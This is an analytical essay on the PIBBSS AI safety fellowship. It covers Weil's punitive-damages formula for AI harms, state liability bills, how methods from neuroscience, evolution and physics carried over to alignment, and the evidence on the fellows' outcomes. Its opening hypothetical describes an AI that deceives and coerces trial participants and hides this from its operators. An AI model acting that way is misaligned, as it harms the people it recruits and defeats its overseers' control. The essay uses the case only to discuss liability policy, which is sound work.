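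Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

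0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to the $100,000.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (c / C) × (e / E)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, c is the plaintiff's own loss, and C is the total expected loss that courts could compensate. The term e measures how far precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected harm from such accidents halves the catastrophic risk, e is 1, and if it cuts that risk by only 10%, e is 0.2. E is the average of e over all the accidents that courts could compensate. An accident with little connection to catastrophe therefore adds little to the damages owed.

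The formula depends heavily on what C means. Weil suggests that courts could estimate C from the harm the system actually did, since the company would presumably withdraw the system after the accident. That estimate is accurate if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, a company that would owe $2 billion afterwards would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

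If the court instead uses the loss expected before deployment, C is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, and each participant receives $200 million. The company's expected payment is then correct, but the total bill after an accident is $20 billion, twice the insurance limit Weil mentioned. The scheme therefore works best when small accidents are much more likely than catastrophes.

Weil accepts a version of this limit. In the comments on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a reader worried that a catastrophe might come without any smaller accident first. Weil agreed that the framework wouldn't work well if companies expected few warnings. He also saw a danger that companies would prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large risk, which the term e is supposed to discourage.

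### The legal objection

US courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a company whose system causes an accident may have shown neither. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of awards. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), punitive damages of more than ten times the compensation are generally unconstitutional, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation.

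Weil replies that punitive damages are mainly meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little, and that this can be necessary even without malice. He told AXRP that courts probably won't change the rule, but state legislatures could. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness. His reply answers the objection about malice better than the one about the size of awards, because a state can change its own tort law but can't overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

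Another objection, a practical one, is that juries can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the jury in the drug case had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who prefer to use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil would rely mainly on tort law, with compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities.

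### What lawmakers and scholars did next

Legislators have proposed strict liability for AI developers, but no state has adopted Weil's full scheme. In March 2025 the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quoted Weil supporting a bill on liability for accidental harm to people who weren't using the AI system. FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) records that a Senate committee held the bill for further study two weeks later.

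Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced another version, *H 8052* (2026), the following February. It makes developers liable, no matter how careful they were, if an AI system does something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal for a human adult. The rule doesn't apply if the user, or a company that modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. In the drug example, the developer would probably owe the $10 million in compensation, but the bill has no provision for the other $2 billion.

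The new version is more favorable to developers in one respect. The 2025 text, *H 5224*, let a developer escape strict liability by proving that its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. In the 2026 text, that proof protects the developer from every kind of liability, apparently even if the developer itself was negligent.

New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025) would apply strict liability only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) shows that the bill was back in committee in January 2026. The page's summary does not mention punitive damages.

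In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Weil had told AXRP that product liability is unlikely to help much with the risks he worries about, because victims usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

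Legal scholars are also looking for ways to handle harms that would bankrupt a company. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal in which rival AI companies would jointly cover damages that one of them couldn't pay. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, based on factors such as computing power and revenue. This would give companies a reason to watch each other, and it wouldn't require a small accident first. But the money would arrive only after a disaster, and the scheme still couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction.

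PIBBSS credits Weil with establishing tort law as a plausible way to reduce existential risk, and cites positive reviews from the AI safety community and coverage by Vox. Weil sits on the organisation's board, so its assessment isn't independent. The Rhode Island bill is better evidence that lawmakers are interested, although Weil's endorsement of it doesn't show that the idea came from him. He was still presenting the full proposal, including punitive damages, at Harvard College (2026) in February.

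Two other 2023 fellows studied how people might misuse AI or be misled by it. Sammy Martin analysed the misuse of very powerful AI, including scenarios of AI-driven war, and outlined six strategies for governing its development. Erin Cooper planned to distinguish manipulative from good-faith communication by AI and ask when a user is justified in trusting an AI system, but submitted no written work.

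### Why did PIBBSS attract fewer social theorists?

Nora and Dusan still thought there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems. They explained the shortfall by saying that PIBBSS had gained more traction in the natural sciences, but this mostly restates it. The way PIBBSS recruited probably contributed, because fellows usually needed a mentor from alignment research, and someone trained in mathematics or machine learning can judge a neuroscientist's proposal more easily than a political theorist's. Early success with neuroscientists would also have helped PIBBSS reach more of them through its contacts.

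The projects that succeeded are consistent with this. Vallinder used a game with exact payoffs, Oldenburg used Bayesian inference, and Weil turned a legal theory into a formula. Weil works in law and economics, which judges legal rules by their effects on incentives and welfare. He told AXRP that many legal scholars see tort law differently, for instance as a way for society to express disapproval. Such a scholar, or a historian of institutions, would have had less to offer a mentor who wanted a model or an experiment.

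The Cooperative AI Foundation's track may help, because it starts from problems that some social scientists already study. According to the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (July 2025), the track supports projects that reduce the risks from interacting AI systems or make advanced AI better at cooperating. The foundation named Vallinder there as its example of a recent fellow. Vallinder originally planned to study public goods and coordination games as well, but the paper with Hughes covers only the Donor Game. Much of the remaining work, such as mixing different models in one society or letting the agents gossip, would suit an economist or an anthropologist.

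## How well did the scientists' methods transfer?

Some fellows relied on their home disciplines much more than others. The most detailed evidence about which kinds of project worked comes from PIBBSS's review of the 2022 fellowship. The organisers sorted that summer's 18 projects into six areas and compared how easily ideas from other sciences had carried over.

### The 2022 portfolio

| Area | Typical subjects | Fellows | Projects |
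|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Agency, optimisation and cognition | About 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many types and sizes | About 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | The nature and moral status of minds | About 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | Interpretability, training, value learning, deception | About 5 | 5 |
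| Ethics of machine learning | Effects of AI on knowledge and society | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | Machine-learning experiments and engineering | 2 | 2 |

The first three areas made up 50 to 55% of the projects, according to PIBBSS, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Results in the foundations of prosaic alignment varied more, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The prosaic projects that succeeded tended to come from fellows who already knew machine learning.

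These percentages describe very few projects. The first three areas had nine between them, so "roughly half" means four or five. PIBBSS gave no success rate for the five projects on prosaic foundations, but suppose one of them succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. If six successes fell at random among the 14 projects, the prosaic group would get one or none about 24% of the time, so even a gap that large could easily be luck.

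The link with machine-learning knowledge is based on the same five projects. It may also have little to do with transfer, because a fellow who can already train and inspect a network will probably make more progress in three months whether or not the borrowed idea is good.

### Shared vocabulary or shared questions?

The organisers thought that agency was easier because alignment researchers already share a vocabulary with neighbouring disciplines. A decision theorist and an alignment researcher mean nearly the same thing by "utility" or "belief", so they can start debating ideas right away. The same goes for information theory, complex-systems science and much of cognitive science. But an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning must first decide what counts as a genome, a generation or an environment. PIBBSS concluded that such projects needed new concepts.

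But perhaps the projects on agency went well because little had to be transferred. If a philosopher of agency joins a field that already studies the philosophy of agency, gaining a capable philosopher is useful, but it doesn't show that the field lacked ideas from outside. PIBBSS's own description fits this reading quite well. It compared its influence on these projects to a gentle selection pressure that nudged fellows towards the questions in their disciplines that matter for alignment.

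One way to choose between the two readings is to ask whether a project used something alignment researchers didn't already have. Much of the 2022 work was unpublished when PIBBSS reviewed it, so later cohorts are a better test. Soto's work on updatelessness and Wache's on factored spaces extended research that people at MIRI had begun, which favours the second reading. Johnson's argument that agents prefer energy-saving abstractions brought in something new from biology, though it is uncertain whether it applies to machines.

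The 2023 theorem linking reflective stability to dynamic consistency falls somewhere in between. Reflective stability is a term from alignment research, and dynamic consistency comes from economics and decision theory, so the proof let alignment researchers use what economists already know about dynamic consistency. Someone still had to notice the connection and prove it, but the two fields were close enough that stating the theorem took no more than a summer.

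The known cases in agent foundations tend to support the less flattering reading. The organisers' explanation could still be right, because shared questions usually come with shared vocabulary, and nine projects aren't enough to separate the two.

### The easiest transfers were the furthest from practice

The organisers conceded that the areas where transfer was easiest affect safety mostly indirectly. Research on agency might improve predictions of how AI systems will behave, or help later researchers interpret systems and specify what they should do. The fellows struggled most with prosaic work, which is closer to what developers build.

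PIBBSS referred readers to Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022) for more on this indirect effect. The paper examines MIRI's attempt to make AI safer through a deeper theory of agents, and uses "levels of indirection" for the assumptions that lie between research and its effect on safety. For a theorem about ideal agents to matter, for example, it might have to be true that real systems resemble those agents, that researchers can find the relevant quantities inside a network, that the result survives approximation, and that developers use it. If each assumption independently has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 24%, compared with 49% for two assumptions.

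A precise theory can support further theories built on top of it, as the theories of mathematics and physics do. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, which may make useful predictions close to home but can't bear another level. Rice and Manheim describe four arguments for research on agents, and the arguments differ in how precise a theory they need:

- **Incidental utility:** the research produces something useful for safety, even if other research would be more useful.
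- **Deconfusion:** people need to be less confused about agency before they can align advanced AI, and even an imprecise theory might help with that.
- **Precise specification:** a precise theory would let developers build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** a precise theory would let researchers predict roughly what any agent will do, however its developers built it.

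The last two differ in one logical symbol. Let P(x) mean that we understand and can predict how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory for which

∃x P(x)

(there is some system we can predict), while prediction requires one for which

∀x P(x)

The PIBBSS founders hope for principles that hold whatever a system is made of. This resembles the much more demanding claim that we can predict all networks, because the principles would have to cover networks that nobody designed with the theory in mind.

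Critics doubt that such a theory exists or that it would help. Rice and Manheim cite Rohin Shah, who expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to build on, and Paul Christiano, who suspects that good reasoning is messy. Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that earlier formal models of ideal agents do not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. The fellows' projects are easiest to defend on grounds of incidental utility or deconfusion, but the benefits expected on those grounds are also the smallest.

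Ryan Kidd of MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 with this trade-off in mind. Kidd argued in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that some of this basic research has a low chance of success but could be critical if approaches based on current AI fail. Ammann replied in the comments that better theories of agency and learning would be valuable in a wider range of futures. She also thought that basic research benefits greatly from close contact with experiments and will probably inform work based on current AI soon.

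Kidd thought PIBBSS had a decent record of helping academics from outside computer science apply their skills in new ways. The examples were Soto's decision theory, Weil's tort law and the affiliate Adam Shai's work with computational mechanics, a theory from physics. Kidd was an outsider but also a donor, and admitted not knowing how to evaluate such speculative research. Although Shai is a neuroscientist, none of the three examples applied a discovery about a brain, an organism or an ant colony.

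### Theorems, methods, analogies and habits

So far, "transfer" has covered theorems, experimental methods, analogies and research habits. Transferring each one depends on a different kind of similarity between a fellow's old subject and the new one.

| What the fellow brings | Example | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Corlouer's test of singular learning theory | The theorem's assumptions hold |
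| An experimental method | Mainali's use of population geometry | The measurement tracks what the network computes |
| An analogy | Lutz's comparison with army ants | The systems are alike in the respect that matters |
| A research habit | Clarke's check for independence | Very little |

Researchers can find out exactly where a theorem fails to apply, but an analogy is much harder to refute. Watanabe's results remain true of Bayesian learners, while Corlouer's simulations identified flat directions in which ordinary training behaves differently. Lutz's comparison with ants was a good reason to look for abilities that only a group of models has. Finding none would not show that the comparison was bad, though, and finding some would not show that they arose as they do in ants.

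Clarke's test of whether latents occur independently relied least on any resemblance between cells and networks. A biologist would routinely check an assumption like that. PIBBSS has criticised interpretability research for doing too little to falsify the null hypothesis that an apparent pattern means nothing. If that criticism is right, careful empirical scientists can contribute even where brains and networks have little in common, though such success is not evidence of shared principles of intelligence.

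The evidence on methods is mixed. The 2023 fellow who warned that some neuroscience methods might be no use in interpretability also told Nora and Dusan that artificial networks might share some regularities with biological ones, and that a general theory might eventually connect the two.

### More work on current models

By 2024 the fellowship had moved closer to the kind of research that had gone worst in 2022. About half of the 12 fellows worked on language models, compared with fewer than a third of the 18 fellows in 2023. They included Clarke, Vallinder and Agustín Martínez Suñé, the last of whom combined language models with automated planning, an older technique in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Martínez Suñé aimed to give measurable safety guarantees for agents built on language models.

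The organisers reported that this cohort produced more publication-ready work than the previous one, and one mentor rated a paper at about the 70th percentile of interpretability research. Transfer to current AI therefore seems to have become easier, but several things had changed at once. The fellows were more senior, PIBBSS had planned to favour people with machine-learning experience for such projects, and language models had become easier to experiment on. Vallinder, for example, could test a theory about the evolution of cooperation by writing prompts, without first working out what a gene corresponds to in a neural network.

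PIBBSS said that a lack of exposure to machine-learning engineering often held back senior people from theoretical fields. It responded by pairing them with experienced engineers and teaching them to write code that others could reuse. So for experimental work, a specialist and an alignment mentor often need an engineer as well.

The shift also had a drawback. After the 2024 summer, the organisers planned to balance technical and theoretical work better in later cohorts, because they saw the diversity of their research as the programme's usual strength.

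### What neuroscience has contributed to interpretability

Researchers outside PIBBSS have tried the same transfers, and their results are a useful check on the organisers' judgement. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two close matches between methods in neuroscience and interpretability. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier used to detect some fact, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. It is essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use on brain scans. The other is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed for recordings of brain activity and others later applied to artificial networks.

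The second case is clearly a transfer, but the first might not be, because two fields facing the same problem can invent the same method separately. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the problems are very similar, and that many more ideas from neuroscience have yet to be tried on AI.

A method can transfer perfectly and still mislead researchers. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a small network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, one with a simple linear rule and the other with a complicated rule. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last internal layer the easy answer explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard answer only about 5%. A researcher who looked for the main patterns of activity would see the easy question and could miss the hard one.

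Similarity analysis had a related problem. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained only on the hard question didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the activity. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a complicated rule in several ways. For example, to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, one network could have a unit for "A but not B" and another for "B but not A". A second network could have units for "A or B" and "A and B".

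| A, B | XOR | First network's units | Second network's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both networks can compute XOR from their units. But the first represents 0, 0 and 1, 1 identically, while the second does the same for 0, 1 and 1, 0. Comparing which inputs look alike inside each network would therefore indicate that the two are doing different things.

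Lampinen and colleagues wrote mainly for neuroscientists, who can't easily check their methods on a brain because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A researcher can decide what an artificial network should learn and then see whether the method finds it. Artificial networks can therefore help neuroscientists find flaws in their tools, and fellows who import those tools need to run the same checks.

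The analogy between artificial neurons and brain cells has transferred less well than the methods. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it misled early interpretability researchers. A biological neuron is a physical object that scientists can isolate and measure, so these researchers assumed that an artificial "neuron" was also a natural unit with its own meaning. Simulating one biological neuron may take about 1,000 artificial ones, which suggests that the comparison is loose.

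This is a good argument against borrowing the textbook picture of a neuron, but a weaker one against inviting neuroscientists. Many of them had already moved from studying single cells to studying populations of cells, and one might have warned interpretability researchers sooner.

### Evolution and training, now with equations

The organisers' chief example of a difficult transfer was from evolutionary theory to deep learning. A formal link between the two already existed in 2020, when Whitelam, Selin and colleagues published *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They studied networks trained by random mutation, a procedure that changes the weights at random and then accepts or rejects the change. They proved that for very small mutations this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, and that the noise cancels out when averaged over many runs.

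The philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that the rule for accepting mutations comes from physics, where it describes systems at a given temperature, rather than from population genetics. In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), Grimmer starts from evolutionary theory instead and asks what would make gradient descent a faithful simulation of an evolving population.

Since a single training run has no population of its own, Grimmer treats it as one small group within a much larger population that reproduces asexually. Let V be the variance of traits within the group, which also sets the size of its learning steps, and let μ² be the variance that mutation adds in each generation. To a first approximation, the random drift W of the group must then satisfy

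W = μ² − (Vₙₑₓₜ − V)

Any variation lost from the group's internal variance, V, has to reappear as random movement of the whole group, whose variance is W. If mutation adds 0.01 and V falls from 0.05 to 0.04, W is 0.02. If V instead rises from 0.04 to 0.05, W is zero. V can't rise by more than mutation adds, because W would then be negative, which is impossible for a variance.

With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced methods become valid simulations of asexual evolution. Adam, a widely used training method, needs a small change first. Grimmer claims no new algorithm apart from the noise rule and describes the contribution as mainly interpretive.

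This supplies some of what the organisers missed in 2022, including counterparts in training to mutation and genetic drift. It is less helpful for the alignment argument from human evolution, because humans reproduce sexually, which the proof excludes, and because a better equation for selection doesn't cover what people learn to want during their lives.

The correspondence may still suggest hypotheses. In simulated evolution, high mutation rates favour organisms that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness, a result biologists call "survival of the flattest". Grimmer credits earlier researchers with linking this to flat minima in neural networks, where small changes to the parameters do little harm.

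### Physics

Methods from physics have probably transferred furthest, partly because physicists already had mathematics for systems with very many interacting parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging and match its tools with older ones from physics. Theorists study infinitely wide networks much as physicists study infinitely large volumes of gas, because the fluctuations disappear and the equations become solvable. Some of this work already has practical uses, such as letting developers tune settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one. But Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in daily deep learning practice, and that developers still find most of their methods by trial and error.

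Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, separate the concepts of physics from its methods and from its mindset, such as the habit of stating where an approximation stops working. The concepts need particular care. It is tempting to treat the noise in training as a temperature. In a simple physical system, the time needed to escape from a valley would then grow as

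τ ∝ exp(ΔL / T)

where ΔL is the height of the barrier and T the temperature. If the barrier is five times the temperature, halving the temperature makes escape take about 150 times as long. But the noise in stochastic gradient descent changes from place to place, and Huang and Deng report theoretical work in which the escape time follows a power law in the learning rate instead. If the power were three, halving the learning rate would make escape take only eight times as long. Someone who trusted the analogy would be wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

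Researchers also still disagree about what causes the heavy-tailed noise that Erickson studied in the 2024 fellowship. Some explain it with a process from physics in which a particle occasionally makes very long jumps. Others think the tails are heavy because the noise depends on the current parameters. In language models, the cause may be the text itself, since a few words are extremely common and most are rare. All three explanations would produce much the same statistics, and only someone who also knew how language models represent their training data would think of the last one.

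## What became of the fellows, and how strong is the evidence?

From the start, the organisers expected the fellowship to produce more than research results. After the first summer, PIBBSS concluded that most of the value had come from researchers understanding AI risk and promising research directions better, which could affect their later careers as well as their publications. One early doubt was that people from such varied fields might be less likely to keep working on alignment in the long term. The organisers saw no sign of this in 2022, but said it was largely too early to tell.

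### What organisers, mentors and fellows reported

PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. It also believed the fellowship had significantly affected what 12 of them did next. Some fellows changed their research direction or career, took new jobs, or began helping other people into the field. Three to five long-term collaborations came out of the summer. One fellow was organising a workshop on AI risk for a 2023 conference on artificial life, and three were writing an introduction to the subject for physicists and biologists.

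The figure of 12 depends on a guess about what these people would otherwise have done. PIBBSS explained the figure by noting that many fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. But someone who applies to spend a summer on alignment may already be looking for a way into the field. ChatGPT also came out less than three months after the fellowship ended, and many academics then became interested in AI without any fellowship.

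Of the ten mentors who answered a survey that year, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those said it was better. Besides the research, mentors valued the chance to develop their own ideas with someone from another field and to meet possible collaborators.

For 2023, Nora and Dusan reported that fellows and mentors were satisfied overall, but they published selected comments instead of percentages. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages in about six weeks at the Prague office. Another counted about ten new actual or potential collaborators and about 30 people they now felt comfortable approaching with research questions. One mentor, a longstanding alignment researcher, gave a fellow a 20% chance of eventually surpassing everyone else in the field.

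The organisers chose which comments to publish, so these can show that some people got a great deal out of the summer, but not how the typical or least satisfied fellow felt.

Nora and Dusan thought that the 2023 fellowship had also done more than the first to bring people into AI risk research who would not otherwise have entered it. Some fellows joined the Astra fellowship or safety organisations such as Apart and the Transformative Futures Institute. Others taught university courses on AI safety or became PIBBSS affiliates. The organisers were pleasantly surprised by the fellows' "lasting commitment", but they had observed it for less than a year, since they published their review while still choosing the 2024 fellows.

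In PIBBSS's figures for 2024, six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Most found mentoring more useful than their typical work. Feedback from that summer included a request for more structured support after the fellowship. The 2022 and 2024 surveys asked mentors different questions, so we can't use them to tell whether the programme improved.

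PrincInt does not appear to have published a similar review for 2025 or 2026. In its call for applications for summer 2026, it wrote that past fellows had gone on to AI safety labs, the UK's AI Security Institute, academia and independent research, but it did not give numbers for each.

### Why so much of the early work stayed unpublished

A reader asked why the organisers had not linked to the 2022 projects they praised. They replied that some manuscripts were still under review and some projects were still in progress. Some fellows also wanted to check their results first or worried that publishing them could be hazardous. PIBBSS let each fellow and mentor decide the form and content of any output. It thought the lack of public output was fairly easy to justify where a promising project had turned into a long-term collaboration.

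PIBBSS also argued that outsiders would struggle to evaluate a project from partial results, especially when its value depended on a mentor's own view of what matters. It therefore published neither a showcase of the research nor an evaluation of each project.

Later events support part of this explanation. The study of how animals and artificial agents learn over a lifetime began in the 2022 fellowship and did not appear at a conference until 2024, so a count of papers at the end of the first summer would have missed it. But the explanation also makes failure hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether a missing paper means that the project was going well enough to continue or that the fellow had dropped it.

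### Where some of the fellows went

On its homepage in February 2026, Principles of Intelligence counted 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". The four summer cohorts from 2022 to 2025 had only 67 people, so the total probably includes others, such as affiliates. We also can't infer much from it about how many people changed careers, because many fellows came from universities and could count as "placed" if they simply went back to one.

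Jan Kirchner made one of the clearest moves into alignment research. An old forum profile under the name Jan describes a PhD student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. The Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* profile now lists him as a researcher at Anthropic working on alignment and model safety. He helped write the technical report on GPT-4 and contributed to research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He credits the fellowship with giving him the environment he needed to leave neuroscience for alignment. By 2023 he was mentoring a fellow.

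Agustín Martínez Suñé moved into AI safety without leaving academia. After the summer of 2024, PIBBSS reported that he had an informal offer of a postdoctoral position and had begun setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. He has since become a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, so in his case we can check an early report against what happened.

Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He works on decision theory, the philosophy of AI, and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief). He says that the relationships and experiences from the fellowship still influence how he thinks about his work, which would not be apparent from his job title alone.

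Gabriel Weil's job title is even less informative, because he was a law professor before the fellowship and is one now, at Touro University. His subject, however, changed from climate law to AI. He also holds a non-resident position at the Institute for Law & AI, and says the fellowship gave him his start in AI safety.

Eleni Angelou, from the 2023 cohort, held another fellowship in winter 2026, at the Centre for the Governance of AI. People often enter a new field through a series of temporary positions like this, and a survey at the end of one summer can't show whether those positions will lead to a permanent job. Joel Christoph, an economist and former fellow, founded 10Billion.org, an organisation that doesn't fit easily into any of the homepage's three categories.

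All six people recommend the programme on its homepage, so they are not a random sample. The three published reviews include no named example of a fellow who lost interest in alignment, although there are probably several among more than 60 people. It would be useful to know why they left, for example whether an ecologist couldn't find a paid job in AI safety or decided that ecology had nothing to offer it.

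### Does PIBBSS suit "Connectors"?

Counting jobs at AI companies could also undervalue "Connectors", the people PIBBSS may be best placed to help. Connectors link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. MATS introduced the term in a study of the talent that safety teams need, and Ryan Kidd used it when he explained his donation. He contrasted Connectors with "Iterators", the type most MATS participants belong to.

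Kidd thought that Connectors were hard to find, often took years to develop and were in little demand on the AI safety job market. Yet the few who succeed have an outsized influence, usually because they build organisations, research teams or ways of funding others. He considered MATS far from ideal for training them, for three reasons:

- MATS lasts 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension, whereas a Connector would ideally have 12 to 24 months.
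- MATS chooses participants to fit its mentors' preferences, not for their original research ideas.
- Its teaching concentrates on scientific and engineering skills more than on generating ideas, carrying knowledge between fields or noticing what a field lacks.

The first reason doesn't favour the PIBBSS fellowship by itself. The fellowship lasts about 12 weeks, only two more than MATS, and a MATS participant who takes the extension gets roughly twice as long. PIBBSS comes closer to Kidd's ideal when a fellow later becomes an affiliate, as Guillaume Corlouer did. Affiliates get 6 to 12 months of support, so the two programmes together can last 9 to 15 months. Adam Shai, one of the three people Kidd singled out as successes, was an affiliate and not a summer fellow.

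The second reason partly applies to PIBBSS too, since the first cohort's projects came from mentors and most fellows still need a mentor who likes their idea. I put more weight on the third. PIBBSS deliberately teaches people to carry ideas between disciplines and to notice where a comparison fails, and it starts with people who already know a second field well.

Nobody has yet shown that this produces more Connectors, and their rarity makes the claim difficult to test. Suppose that each fellow has a 5% chance of becoming one. The chance that a cohort of 20 produces none is

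0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

So more than a third of cohorts would contain no Connectors even if the programme were working as hoped. After the first summer, the organisers also suspected that much of the value might come from a few exceptional people. If they are right, average ratings from mentors leave out most of what matters, and evaluators need to follow fellows for years.

### How far can we trust the evaluations?

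The organisers chose the fellows, ran the programme, judged the results and used those results to attract money and applicants. In the 2022 review, they announced they had applied for funding to run the fellowship again. The 2024 review opens with an invitation to apply and ends with an appeal for support. Running and evaluating the fellowship were still combined in 2026, when PrincInt advertised for one research manager to do much of the work of planning, running and evaluating that year's programme.

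The organisers have been fairly candid about the first summer's shortcomings, which counts in their favour. But people can be honest about individual failures and still overestimate how much good the whole programme does, particularly after spending a year on it.

Mentors are somewhat more independent, although they had agreed to supervise these fellows and may have liked the projects from the beginning. There were 14 mentors in 2022, but one of them, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of that summer, so probably only 13 could have answered the survey, and three of those didn't. Depending on what those three thought, between 62% and 85% of the 13 considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. The share who considered it a better use was between 46% and 69%, so it may have been less than half.

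More detailed evidence exists, but PIBBSS has not published it. In 2022 the organisers offered to discuss a fuller report with project evaluators, subject to limits on sharing information. The 2023 review draws on an extensive internal report, and the full 2024 report is available to funders. PIBBSS has good reasons to keep some of this private, since a mentor may not want to criticise a junior researcher in public. But it could still publish every survey question with the number of people who gave each answer.

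Open Philanthropy's decision to renew its support is indirect outside evidence about the fellowship. According to its note on the 2025 funding, it had supported PIBBSS in March 2023 and now recommended three more grants. A grant-maker of that size could presumably have asked for the fuller reports before deciding to continue. But the note describes what the money is for and contains no assessment of earlier cohorts. Open Philanthropy also made the grants as part of its work on building capacity in the field, so it may have cared more about bringing people in than about what they found in one summer.

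### What would a better evaluation measure?

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. PIBBSS interviewed about 40 people for the 2022 cohort and ended up with 20 fellows. It could ask everyone it interviewed, including those who never joined, what they are working on two and five years later. This would be cheap, but it would probably overstate the programme's effect, because the organisers tried to choose the people most likely to succeed.

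A lottery would solve that problem. PIBBSS could admit its strongest applicants as usual and fill the last few places by drawing lots among borderline applicants. If it drew five fellows from ten such applicants each year, after four years it would have 20 fellows and 20 comparable non-fellows. Suppose that 12 of the fellows and 6 of the others were then working on AI safety. If the fellowship had no effect, a gap at least that large in the fellows' favour would still occur about 6% of the time. With 50 people in each group and the same proportions, it would occur less than 1% of the time, but reaching that size would take ten years.

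The programme's value depends partly on how many fellows would have moved into AI safety without it. At a marginal cost of about $20,000 per fellow, if 12 fellows in a cohort of 20 changed careers, each change would cost about $33,000. If eight of those 12 would have moved into AI safety anyway, the cost per change would be $100,000.

Fellows' careers are only part of the evidence needed, because someone can work on AI safety for years without making anything safer. Outside researchers could grade fellows' papers alongside papers from other programmes, without knowing which programme each came from. Evaluators could also check whether anyone outside the fellow's own circle had used the results. This would be hardest for theoretical work, where it may take a decade before anyone applies a useful idea.

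PIBBSS could start asking mentors now for predictions that can be checked later. The mentor who gave a fellow a 20% chance of surpassing everyone else in alignment didn't specify a date or a way to judge whether it had happened. Mentors could also answer more modest questions whose answers can be scored, such as "Will this fellow be working on AI safety in three years?" and "Will another research group build on this result?"

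## Why did PIBBSS turn to in-house research, and how far did it go?

Better selection and evaluation could not make the three-month fellowship longer. In that time a biologist has to learn what alignment is, find a problem and make progress on it. Afterwards, they usually go back to an old job or look for a new one. At the start of 2024 PIBBSS began paying a few researchers, called affiliates, to stay for six months or longer. By 2026 it had a research division and was advertising permanent jobs.

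### How the affiliate programme began

The idea goes back to the first summer. In December 2022, PIBBSS listed three formats that might be worth trying besides the fellowship: an introductory course on AI risk for natural and social scientists, workshops on particular disciplines, and a longer programme for people who could already do this kind of research independently. It said it had not yet decided whether any of them was worthwhile.

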